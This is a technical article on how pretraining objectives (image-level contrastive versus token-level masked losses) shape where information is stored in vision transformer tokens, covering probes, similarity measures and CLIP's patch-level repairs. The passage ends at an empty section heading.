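# How pretraining objectives shape where information lives inside vision transformers

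## How a vision transformer stores an image and how information is located in it

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch by a vector, and updates all the vectors together through a stack of identically built layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to image patches with as few changes as possible. Engineers usually pretrain a ViT on a large collection of images and then reuse its vectors for other tasks, such as classification, segmentation (labeling every pixel) and depth estimation.

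Each vector starts out as a description of one patch, but the architecture does not guarantee that it remains one. By the last layer, the vector at the position of a dog's ear may hold information from elsewhere in the image and may have lost information about the ear, so that vector alone may not reveal what the network has represented about the ear. How much the vector changes in these ways depends partly on the pretraining objective, the quantity that training minimizes.

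### From pixels to 197 tokens

Take a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and the model ViT-B/16, where B stands for "Base" and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. The network cuts the photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, and a trainable matrix $\mathbf{E}$ turns them into a vector of $D = 768$ numbers, the patch token. (The two figures agree only by an accident of this model size, but it means that the first step need not throw any pixel information away.) The network then puts one extra vector in front and adds a position embedding to everything:

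$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}^1\mathbf{E};\ \mathbf{x}^2\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}^{196}\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{pos}$$

The extra vector is the [CLS] token. It doesn't correspond to any patch and starts as the same learned vector for every image. Its final state usually serves as the summary of the whole image. Some models add a few more learned tokens, called registers, that also don't correspond to patches. The network can store information in them, and users normally discard their outputs.

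The resulting array of 197 tokens keeps its shape through all 12 blocks, and each of the 196 patch tokens keeps its index. Convolutional networks, the older standard in computer vision, usually shrink their grid as they go deeper.

### Inside a block

A block has two parts, multihead self-attention (MSA) and a small two-layer network (MLP). Layer normalization (LN) comes before each part, and each part adds its output to its input:

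$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

Attention moves information between tokens. From each normalized token it computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors of $D_h = 64$ numbers each, by multiplying with learned matrices. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as $\mathbf{Q}$, $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{V}$,

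$$\mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{V}$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$, and token $i$ is said to "attend to" token $j$ when this weight is large. The softmax makes the 197 weights in each row positive and makes them sum to one, so each token's output is a weighted average of all the value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{D_h}$ to counteract the loss of performance that unscaled dot products show when the vectors have many dimensions.

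Each block of ViT-B runs this computation 12 times in parallel, in 12 heads that each have their own matrices. The block joins the 12 outputs end to end and maps them back to 768 numbers. Heads can have quite different attention patterns. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) averaged attention over 5,000 images and found that some heads attend almost entirely to the token's own position, some cover a neighborhood, some stretch along a row or column, and some attend at a fixed offset, such as to the patch directly above.

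The MLP processes each token separately, so information from one patch can reach another patch's token only through attention. After the first attention step, every patch token may already contain information from every other patch.

Layer normalization looks like a technicality, but it matters a good deal for anyone who measures tokens. The method, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced, takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the numbers within one token $\mathbf{x}$ and rescales them with a learned gain $\mathbf{g}$ and bias $\mathbf{b}$:

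$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{g} \odot \frac{\mathbf{x}-\mu}{\sigma} + \mathbf{b}$$

A token with a much larger norm than its neighbors therefore enters the attention computation at roughly ordinary size. Its norm stays large outside that computation because the addition in the block equations bypasses the normalization. The same token can look extreme or unremarkable depending on whether it is measured before or after the LN.

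Position embeddings give the network its only information about layout. Without them, attention treats the patches as an unordered set, and shuffling the patches would leave the [CLS] output unchanged. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 without position embeddings by fitting a linear classifier to five examples per class on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 64.2% with one learned embedding per patch and 64.0% with either two-dimensional or relative embeddings. Layout thus adds fairly little to classification, which matters when classification is all the training objective rewards.

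*Geometry without Position?* (Shi, Birsak and colleagues, 2026) describes the three common forms of position embedding. Absolute embeddings, as in the equation above, add a vector for the grid position to the token itself, so the token contains position information from the start. Relative embeddings leave the token unchanged and add a bias to the attention score before the softmax, based on the offset between the two patches. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys by position-dependent angles, so that their dot product depends on the difference between positions. With relative and rotary embeddings, position information enters the token only indirectly, through the output of attention.

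### What the residual connection allows

The additions in the block equations are the residual connection, also called the skip connection. Written out over the whole network, they make the final vector of patch $i$ a sum, where $\mathbf{a}_\ell^i$ and $\mathbf{m}_\ell^i$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in block $\ell$:

$$\mathbf{z}_{12}^i = \mathbf{z}_0^i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\mathbf{a}_\ell^i + \mathbf{m}_\ell^i\right)$$

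The original patch embedding is one of 25 terms. If the other 24 are small, or lie in directions that the embedding hardly uses, the patch can still be recovered at the end. Transformers do use separate directions in this way. *Talking Heads*, a study of language models, found layers that write features into small subspaces of the residual path, where later layers read them. It describes these subspaces as communication channels, a concept from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

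The residual connection makes it easy to keep a patch's local content but does not penalize losing it. A block can erase the content by adding its negative, or add something so much larger that the content makes up little of the result.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied networks trained to classify images. In a ViT-B/16, they divided the length of the vector arriving on the residual path by the length of what each part of the network adds to it. The patch tokens changed a lot in the first half of the network while [CLS] barely changed, and the pattern reversed in the second half. When they trained networks without the residual connection in one of the middle blocks, accuracy fell by 4% and the representations before that block had little similarity to those after it.

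They also traced which input pixels influence the token at the center of the image. The output of later attention layers, taken alone, depended on the whole image, but once it was added to the residual stream, the token's own patch dominated again. So in these models, the residual path keeps deep tokens local even though attention covers the whole image.

Residual connections do not force patch tokens to stay local, as another comparison by Raghu and colleagues shows. They trained one ViT to classify from [CLS] and another to classify from the average of its patch tokens (global average pooling), with the same settings apart from a lower learning rate. With [CLS], final tokens in the interior of the image resembled their own input patch more than any other. With averaging, this match was much weaker. In the last layer of the averaging model, a linear classifier on a single patch token did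 about as well as one on all tokens pooled, while single patch tokens of the [CLS] model classified poorly. Both models have the same residual connections, but the loss is computed from [CLS] in one and from the averaged patch tokens in the other.

### Image-level and token-level objectives

An image-level objective computes its loss on one vector for the whole image, either [CLS] or an average, while a token-level objective computes a separate loss for individual patches. When the loss depends only on the final [CLS], the 196 patch vectors that leave block 12 do not affect it, because [CLS] is computed in block 12 from the patch vectors that left block 11. The content of the final patch vectors is a by-product of weights that were trained for another purpose. When the loss depends on the plain average, all 196 vectors receive the same gradient, whatever their patches show, which probably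 helps to explain why Raghu and colleagues found them interchangeable. A token-level objective gives each position its own target, and how closely a token is tied to local content depends on that target. Pixel colors tie it to local content, but another network's vector for the same patch does so only to the extent that the vector is itself local. Many current models combine image-level and token-level objectives.

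### Three senses of "where"

The question of where a network stores its information about the dog can mean three different things.

The location of information can mean a position on the patch grid, such as row 5, column 9. The grid is coarse, and its boundaries visibly affect features in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners. It responds when the corner falls neatly within the grid but fails when the same corner is split across several patches.

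Location can also mean a type of token: patch, [CLS] or register. Only patch tokens correspond to places in the image, so a map of the image cannot show information held in the other two types. Many applications use more than one type. For example, the classifier in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) joins [CLS] to the average of the patch tokens and predicts from the combined vector, so a correct prediction does not show which of the two contained the class information.

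The third part of a complete address is depth, meaning the block being examined. In the classifiers that Raghu and colleagues studied, [CLS] is nearly constant across images for several blocks and gains most of its content late, so information about the class may be in patch tokens at block 6 and in [CLS] at block 12. The patch index is the part that can mislead, because the token at row 5, column 9 keeps that label in every block, even if its content has changed.

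### Probes

Most evidence about where information is located comes from linear probes, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). The experimenter freezes the network, collects tokens from one layer, and trains a linear model to predict some property from them, usually the patch's position, its pixels or the image's class. A token has kept local content if the probe can predict the patch's pixels well from it, and a background token has taken in global information if the probe can predict the image's class from it.

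*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a position example. The study took 5,000 ImageNet images and two networks of the same size, one trained on class labels and one, DINOv2, trained without labels. Probes read a patch's coordinates almost perfectly from early layers of both, and with about 20% accuracy from the deepest. The study then split each token into an overall mean, a part that depends only on position, and a remainder specific to the image:

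$$\mathbf{f}^{(p)}(x) = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\mathrm{p}}^{(p)} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\mathrm{c}}^{(p)}(x)$$

$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\mathrm{p}}^{(p)}$ is the average token at position $p$ over many images, minus the overall mean. Probe accuracy fell to chance on the remainder, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\mathrm{c}}$. The position information that a linear model can read is therefore an offset that is the same for every image.

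A position probe can also succeed by picking up on image content, since sky, for example, tends to be at the top of photographs. *What DINO saw* (2026) trains probes to predict ramps, which are values that rise across the image from left to right, top to bottom, diagonally or outward from the center. It scores them by $R^2$, the share of variance explained, on patches held out from fitting. To control for image content, the study repeats the test on 100 textures and 100 images of white noise. White noise has no top or bottom, so whatever a probe recovers from it must come from the network's handling of position.

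A good probe score is harder to interpret than it seems. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method for language models, and its objections also apply to vision transformers. A score needs a baseline, because probes extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also memorize its training data. Experimenters check for this by scrambling the labels and measuring the probe's accuracy, and linear probes tend to pass this check better than nonlinear ones. The biggest problem is that a probe can read information from a token that the network itself may never use. Belinkov cites experiments on models whose training data held a property constant, so that it could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from those models' vectors. Showing that a network uses the information requires an intervention, such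 as altering the token and observing how the output changes. A poor score is also weak evidence that information is absent, since it may be there in a form that no linear model can read.

### Attention distance

Attention distance describes how far a head reaches. It averages the distance between the querying patch and all others, weighted by attention, where $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the place of patch $i$ in the image and $N$ the number of patches:

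$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_j\rVert$$

Experimenters then average over images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged over 128 images and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the picture, while others attend close to the query. They also found that attention distance grows with depth. The pattern depends on the amount of training data. Large ViTs trained on 300 million images had local heads in their early layers, but the same architectures trained on ImageNet alone did not. The smaller ViT-B/32 did develop local heads when trained on ImageNet alone.

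Because the measure is an average, heads with very different attention patterns can get the same score. A head that puts half its weight on its own patch and half on the far corner scores the same as one that attends to a ring at middle distance. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) pairs distance with the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread and distinguishes some of these cases. Neither distance nor entropy measures what information the head moves. A large weight on a value vector near zero moves almost nothing, and in a late block even a neighboring token may carry information that came from the other side of the image several blocks earlier.

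### Similarity between tokens and between layers

Cosine similarity, $\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}/(\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert)$, compares the directions of two tokens and ignores their lengths. It is popular because it needs no training. Shi and colleagues used it to measure how much a token depends on position. They cut two overlapping crops from one image, so that identical pixels landed on different grid positions, and compared the tokens for those pixels. For DINOv2, the similarity was 0.68 with a shift of one step and 0.53 with a shift of three. For BEiT, which uses relative position embeddings, it stayed at or above 0.9997.

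They attribute the drop to position, since the shared pixels are the same. This is plausible but not certain, because each crop also has a strip that the other lacks, and attention can carry information from that strip into the shared region. The BEiT figure is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the tokens are stable or that all of BEiT's tokens point in nearly the same direction. Only measuring the similarity between patches that do not match could distinguish these two explanations.

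Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, show that cosine similarity can be a badly misleading measure of how much image information a token carries. In the largest DINOv2 model, the register token with the greatest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, but a handful of enormous dimensions produced that number. The layer normalization before attention shrinks these dimensions, and queries and keys can ignore them altogether, so the remaining dimensions can carry information that differs from image to image. Where similarity is measured also matters for ordinary tokens. In a DINOv2 ViT-L, *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the same normalization brings the similarity between [CLS] and patch tokens close to zero.

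Researchers still often compare patches with [CLS]. The point-in-box metric, for example, is the share of images in which the patch most similar to [CLS] lies inside the main object's bounding box. But high similarity does not show that [CLS] depends on that patch. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) masked the patches most similar to [CLS] in a ViT-B/16 classifier, and accuracy did not fall even though the masked patches made up more than half of the image.

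Cosine similarity works only for vectors in the same space. For comparisons between layers or between networks, where dimension 12 in one has nothing to do with dimension 12 in the other, most studies use centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Let $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ hold two representations of the same $n$ images, one image per row, with every column centered on zero. Linear CKA is

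$$\mathrm{CKA}(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{Y}) = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{X}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}\rVert_F\,\lVert\mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when images that are alike in one representation are alike in the other. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged. Stretching single directions does change it, and deliberately so: Kornblith and colleagues prove that an index which ignored all invertible linear changes could not tell any two full-rank representations apart once the dimensions are as numerous as the images.

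Raghu and colleagues used CKA to locate information. They computed it over many images between one final-layer token and the raw pixels at each patch position, producing a heatmap of the input positions that the token resembles. In these heatmaps, interior tokens matched their own patch, while border tokens also resembled other border patches.

When features far outnumber images, even unrelated random features have a CKA near 1, because every image is then about equally unlike every other. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and Raghu and colleagues used an unbiased estimator with batches of 1,024 images. CKA is also sensitive to outliers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports that moving a single example in one of two identical representations can push their CKA almost to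 zero while the classes stay as separable as before. This is a concern for networks in which a few tokens have extremely large norms. Finally, a high CKA between a token and its patch shows only that images similar in one tend to be similar in the other. It does not measure how much of the patch could be reconstructed from the token.

### Segmentation and depth on frozen features

The remaining tests measure how useful the patch tokens are for spatial tasks. The experimenter freezes the network and trains a small head, often just a linear layer, to predict a class (segmentation) or a distance (depth estimation) for every pixel from the patch tokens. The usual segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the number in either, averaged over classes. The depth score is an error, commonly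 the root mean squared difference between predicted and true distance, so lower is better.

These scores are closer to practical use than the others, and they show that tokens vary across the image in a way that follows the scene. But they are poor evidence that a token describes its own patch. A patch of plain white wall is easier to label correctly if its token also encodes that the picture shows a kitchen, so some context leaking into the tokens raises mIoU. The score also depends on the prediction head, because a larger head can combine neighboring tokens to make up for a bad token. Some studies compute an IoU from attention instead. Walmer and colleagues kept the patches that receive 60% of [CLS]'s attention and compared this mask with the object's true outline, using the best attention head in each layer. This measures where attention falls, and a network can score well even if its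 patch tokens segment badly.

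## Contrastive training: global structure at the cost of differences between patches

Contrastive training teaches a network to recognize which inputs belong together, usually two altered copies of one photograph, or a photograph and its caption. The loss is normally computed from a summary of the whole image, so patch tokens affect it only through that summary. The resulting models tell images apart well, but the patch tokens within one image tend to be alike. Either those tokens have lost their local content, or they still hold it in a form that is hard to extract.

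### The loss and its path to the patches

Cut two random crops from one photograph and change their colors a little. The network encodes each of these two "views", and a small projection network maps each [CLS] token to a vector of length one. Call the first view's vector $\mathbf{u}$ and the second's $\mathbf{v}_0$, and let $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_K$ come from other photographs, the "negatives". Training then sets a multiple-choice problem: which of the $K+1$ candidates comes from the same photograph as $\mathbf{u}$? A softmax over the similarities gives each candidate a probability, and the loss is the cross-entropy for the right answer:

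$$p_j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}_j/\tau)}{\sum_{m=0}^{K}\exp(\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}_m/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_0 = -\frac{\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}_0}{\tau} + \log\sum_{m=0}^{K}\exp(\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}_m/\tau)$$

The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how sharply the softmax favors the best match. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced this loss, called InfoNCE. The first term falls as the vectors for two views of a photograph move closer together, and the second falls as the vectors for other photographs move away. The second term prevents the network from minimizing the loss by giving every image the same vector, because that would leave $p_0$ at $1/(K+1)$, no better than guessing.

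The gradient with respect to the summary is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{u}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{K} p_j\mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{v}_0\Big)$$

Everything the network learns from the first view passes through this one vector. To see what reaches the patches, take one attention head in the last block. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the normalized token of patch $i$ as it enters the head, $\mathbf{q}$ the query of [CLS], $a_i$ the weight that [CLS] puts on patch $i$, $\mathbf{c}$ the head's output for [CLS], and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{c}$. The chain rule gives

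$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{x}_i} = a_i\left[\mathbf{W}_V^\top\mathbf{g} + \frac{\mathbf{g}^\top(\mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{c})}{\sqrt{D_h}}\,\mathbf{W}_K^\top\mathbf{q}\right]$$

The vectors $\mathbf{W}_V^\top\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{W}_K^\top\mathbf{q}$ are the same for all 196 patches. Only the numbers that multiply them differ, so no patch has a target of its own. In earlier blocks the gradients vary more, because patches there also attend to one another, but they still derive from the same summary. The patches' own queries in the last block don't appear in the formula, so the loss doesn't depend on where those patches attend in that block, which explains a good deal about CLIP.

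Random cropping also pushes the network toward global content. One crop of a dog may show its head and the other its hind legs. The network can match the two summaries only by encoding what it can infer from either crop alone, such as the breed, so details visible in just one crop don't help.

The findings below concern contrastive losses applied at the image level. Contrastive training does not inherently favor global structure over differences between patches. *ALPS* (2026), for example, applies InfoNCE to patches. Each patch must match the same spot in another view, and the negatives include other locations in the same image. This loss directly rewards differences between patches.

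### MoCo v3 against SimMIM

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) made the classic comparison between MoCo v3 and SimMIM, using ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet without labels. MoCo v3, from *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021), uses InfoNCE and encodes the second view with a slowly moving average of the network's weights. SimMIM uses a token-level objective, training the network to predict the pixels of hidden patches.

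MoCo's attention distance was much greater than SimMIM's, especially in the later layers. Patches in different parts of the image also produced MoCo attention maps with almost the same outline of the main object, whereas SimMIM's maps changed with the querying patch. Park and colleagues call the MoCo pattern attention collapse.

To measure it, they treat attention as a probability distribution. Pick a querying token $q$ at random from the $N$ tokens, then pick a token $k$ with the probability given by the attention weight, so that $p(q,k)=A_{qk}/N$. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much the first choice reveals about the second:

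$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}, \qquad I(q,k) = \sum_{q,k} p(q,k)\log_2\frac{p(q,k)}{p(q)\,p(k)}$$

where $H$ is entropy. Suppose there are just four tokens, so that $H(q)=\log_2 4=2$ bits.

- Every token splits its attention evenly between tokens 1 and 2. Each nonzero $p(q,k)$ is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$, which equals $p(q)\,p(k)$. All the logarithms are zero, and so is the NMI.
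- Each token attends only to itself. The four nonzero entries are $\tfrac14$, while $p(q)\,p(k)=\tfrac1{16}$. This gives $I=4\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\log_2 4=2$ bits. $H(k)$ is also 2 bits, so the NMI is 1.
- Tokens 1 and 2 split their attention between themselves, and tokens 3 and 4 do the same, as if the image contained two objects. Eight entries of $\tfrac18$ give $I=1$ bit and an NMI of 0.5.

NMI measures how much attention depends on the query, but it doesn't measure how far away the attended tokens are. If each of the four tokens attended only to the one diagonally opposite, the NMI would again be 1. Telling local attention from distant attention therefore requires measuring attention distance as well.

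In the later layers, MoCo's NMI was far below SimMIM's. MoCo's third layer was an exception because a few heads had an NMI close to 1 and raised the average. Park and colleagues also found that DINO and a version of the contrastive method SimCLR behaved like MoCo, while the masked methods BEiT and MAE behaved like SimMIM. DINO trains without negatives, so pushing different images apart can't be necessary for the pattern, but MoCo, SimCLR and DINO all use an image-level loss.

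### What collapsed attention does to the tokens

If every patch has the same attention weights, attention adds the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to every patch token. This collapse makes the tokens more alike but doesn't by itself erase the differences between them. For example, the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding $(3,3)$ to both gives $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, which have a similarity of 0.96, but the difference between them is still $(1,-1)$.

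The measurements fit this account fairly well. In MoCo's later layers, cosine similarity was high between the tokens of an image, between heads, and between a token before and after attention. Park and colleagues also computed singular values, which measure how widely a set of vectors spreads in each direction. For the tokens of one image, MoCo's layers barely increased the spread and sometimes reduced it, while SimMIM's increased it. For whole images, each represented by the average of its tokens, the result was reversed. MoCo shifts all the tokens of an image together, in a direction that differs between images.

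A Fourier analysis of the token grid, which separates slow variation across the image from rapid variation between neighboring patches, was consistent with this. MoCo had much less rapid variation. When tested on images with altered textures, linear classifiers using MoCo's features relied more on shape and less on texture than those using SimMIM's. High-frequency noise also hurt SimMIM's performance more than MoCo's.

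The two models also differed across layers. Linear probes classified images more accurately from SimMIM's features in the early layers and from MoCo's in the late ones. SimMIM's probe accuracy fell in its last layers, which seem to serve as a decoder that turns features back into pixels. When Park and colleagues reset a few early blocks to random weights before fine-tuning, SimMIM lost more accuracy than MoCo. Resetting late blocks mostly hurt MoCo more, though they ran this test only once.

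They then trained with the masked image modeling (MIM) and contrastive learning (CL) losses together, using $\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIM}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$. With $\lambda=0.2$, attention still depended on the query in early layers but collapsed in late layers. The hybrid reached 42.2 mIoU on ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark with 150 classes, compared with 39.7 for MoCo and 35.4 for SimMIM. On iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of species photographs, it classified 68.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.2% for MoCo and 62.1% for SimMIM.

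MoCo beats SimMIM by more than four points on ADE20K, which fits poorly with one of the study's main conclusions, that contrastive training is unsuited to dense prediction because its tokens are too uniform. That conclusion rests largely on object detection results collected from other papers, whose training recipes differed. The study's claim that contrastive models gain little from size is also weakly supported. Memory limits forced Park and colleagues to train ViT-L with a quarter of the batch size used for the other models, and a smaller batch gives InfoNCE fewer negatives.

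The attention measurements are more reliable, but they date from a period when researchers pretrained mostly on ImageNet. The larger contrastive models since then have mostly learned from image-text pairs, and their developers have measured segmentation rather than NMI.

### Why CLIP's patches don't match their words

CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), replaces the second view with a caption. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and an InfoNCE loss trains the model to match each image to its caption, and each caption to its image, within the batch. The [CLS] token represents the image in this comparison, as *DeCLIP* (2025) explains. A trained CLIP can classify pictures into categories it never had labels for by comparing [CLS] with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

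CLIP does very badly when the same method is used for segmentation, with each patch token compared with the vector for every class name and labeled with the best match. *SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) reports that CLIP exceeds 70% accuracy on ImageNet with good prompts, but that a ViT-B/16 CLIP reaches just 3.1 mIoU on ADE20K, where supervised models get around 40. In a picture of flamingos by a lake, CLIP found the right categories but labeled the birds as water and the water as flamingo. Its last-layer attention maps were nearly the same for different query points, much like MoCo's.

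*Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (Zhou, Loy and Dai, 2021) argues that CLIP must still learn about parts of images, because matching a caption that describes a batter, an umpire and what each is doing requires recognizing the separate elements. This is persuasive, but the match doesn't depend on which token holds the information about the umpire, as long as it reaches [CLS].

Architecture matters here as much as the loss. *CLIPSelf* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classified boxed objects in the COCO photo collection using either the features inside the box or a separate crop of the box. For CLIP models built on convolutional networks, the features inside the box gave higher accuracy once the input was large enough. For ViTs trained with the same objective, they gave much lower accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reached 29.3% with the features inside the box and 63.8% with crops. An image-level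 contrastive loss does not require patch features to describe their own locations, and a ViT can lose this local information more easily because its attention spans the whole image from the first block.

### Repairs in the last attention layer

The first repair, MaskCLIP, comes from Zhou and colleagues and follows from how [CLS] forms. In the last block, attention gives [CLS] a weighted sum of the patches' values, passed through a linear layer $F$. Because $F$ is linear, the sum can move outside it:

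$$F\Big(\sum_i a_i\mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{x}_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i\,F(\mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Each term $F(\mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{x}_i)$ is one patch's contribution to a vector that training aligned with text, so it may be close to the text embeddings that describe that patch. The normal patch output mixes these terms using weights from the patch's own query, but the training loss did not depend on those weights. MaskCLIP drops the queries and keys in that layer and uses each patch's own term as its output. On PASCAL Context, a benchmark with 59 classes of objects and surroundings, this raised a ViT-B/16 from 9.0 to 21.7 mIoU with no additional training.

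Wang and colleagues let patches exchange information again, but only with patches that resemble them. They compare queries with queries and keys with keys:

$$\mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top}{\tau}\right) + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{K}\mathbf{K}^\top}{\tau}\right)$$

A token is usually most similar to itself, so in SCLIP each patch keeps much of its own value and adds the values of similar patches. SCLIP averaged 38.2 mIoU over eight segmentation benchmarks, compared with 30.3 for MaskCLIP and 14.1 for unmodified CLIP.

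On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of common objects, SCLIP scored 59.1. Replacing CLIP's learned matrices in the similarity computation with a single random matrix still gave 57.1. A random matrix cannot group patches by object, so tokens from the same object must already resemble one another when they enter the last block. Sharpening the original attention raised the score only from 18.8 to 21.7 at best, and further sharpening lowered it. Much of the original attention therefore goes to the wrong patches, rather than simply being spread too widely.

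Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, tested the effect of diffuse attention separately. They replaced softmax, whose weights are never zero, with entmax, which sets low weights to exactly zero. With CLIP's original queries and keys, this raised a ViT-B/16's score from 13.4 to 23.3 mIoU on VOC, but only from 1.7 to 2.2 on ADE20K. Query-to-query attention gained much more on ADE20K, from 5.7 to 12.9. Value-to-value attention, which was already concentrated on the right patches, did slightly worse with entmax. Removing stray weights therefore helps, but mostly when the remaining weights are on related patches.

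They conclude that CLIP's local signal is "suppressed rather than lost". The evidence is good for ViT-B/16 but weaker for the larger ViT-L/14. On VOC, value-to-value attention with softmax scored 45.3 for the smaller model and 24.6 for the larger one, and entmax raised the larger model's score only to 30.9.

### Repairs by further training

CLIPSelf, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses CLIP's whole-image representations to train its patch features. A frozen copy of CLIP is the teacher, and a second copy is the student. The student encodes a full image, and the method divides that image into a random grid of up to six by six rectangles. For each rectangle, it averages the student's patch features into one vector $\mathbf{s}$, while the teacher encodes the rectangle as a separate image and returns its image summary $\mathbf{t}$. The loss is $1-\cos(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{t})$, averaged over rectangles,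 so training needs no captions or labels.

Six passes over COCO's training images raised accuracy on boxed objects from 18.2% to 72.1% for a ViT-B/16 from EVA-CLIP, a family of CLIP-style models. The student trained on larger images than the original had, so Wu and colleagues tested whether image size explained the gain. Training on equally large images with ordinary captions raised accuracy to only about 52%. That is still a large improvement for an image-level loss, which suggests that part of the original weakness came from a mismatch in image size.

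Another experiment directly tests what a patch token encodes. It finds the closest match to the token at each location in an image among 50 candidates, once among whole images and once among regions. Before CLIPSelf, the closest match was the token's own image 67.0% of the time and its own region 34.7% of the time. Afterward, those figures were 28.4% and 57.1%. These tokens already had the MaskCLIP modification, which switches off attention in the last block, so the global content must have entered them earlier, and no change to the last block can keep it out.

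The same conclusion follows from how much of the network needs retraining. Updating only the last three layers gave 45.0% accuracy on boxed objects, six gave 59.4%, nine gave 68.7% and all twelve gave 72.1%. These results don't show that the early layers had discarded the local content, because they may have kept it in a form that three retrained layers are too few to decode. CLIPSelf's success doesn't show that the content was kept either, because a retrained network has access to the pixels and can extract it afresh. Only repairs that leave the weights unchanged can show what the original tokens contained.

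Later methods have improved on these results. *Refining CLIP's Spatial Awareness* (2025) builds on CLIPSelf and raises CLIPSelf's COCO score for detecting objects from categories without training labels from 37.6 to 40.9 with a ViT-B/16. Reports of side effects differ somewhat. *ATAS* argues that such repairs often align small regions with words but reduce semantic coherence, and *Reconstructing CLIP for Open Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2026) finds noisy semantics in CLIPSelf's features.

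### Local losses during pretraining

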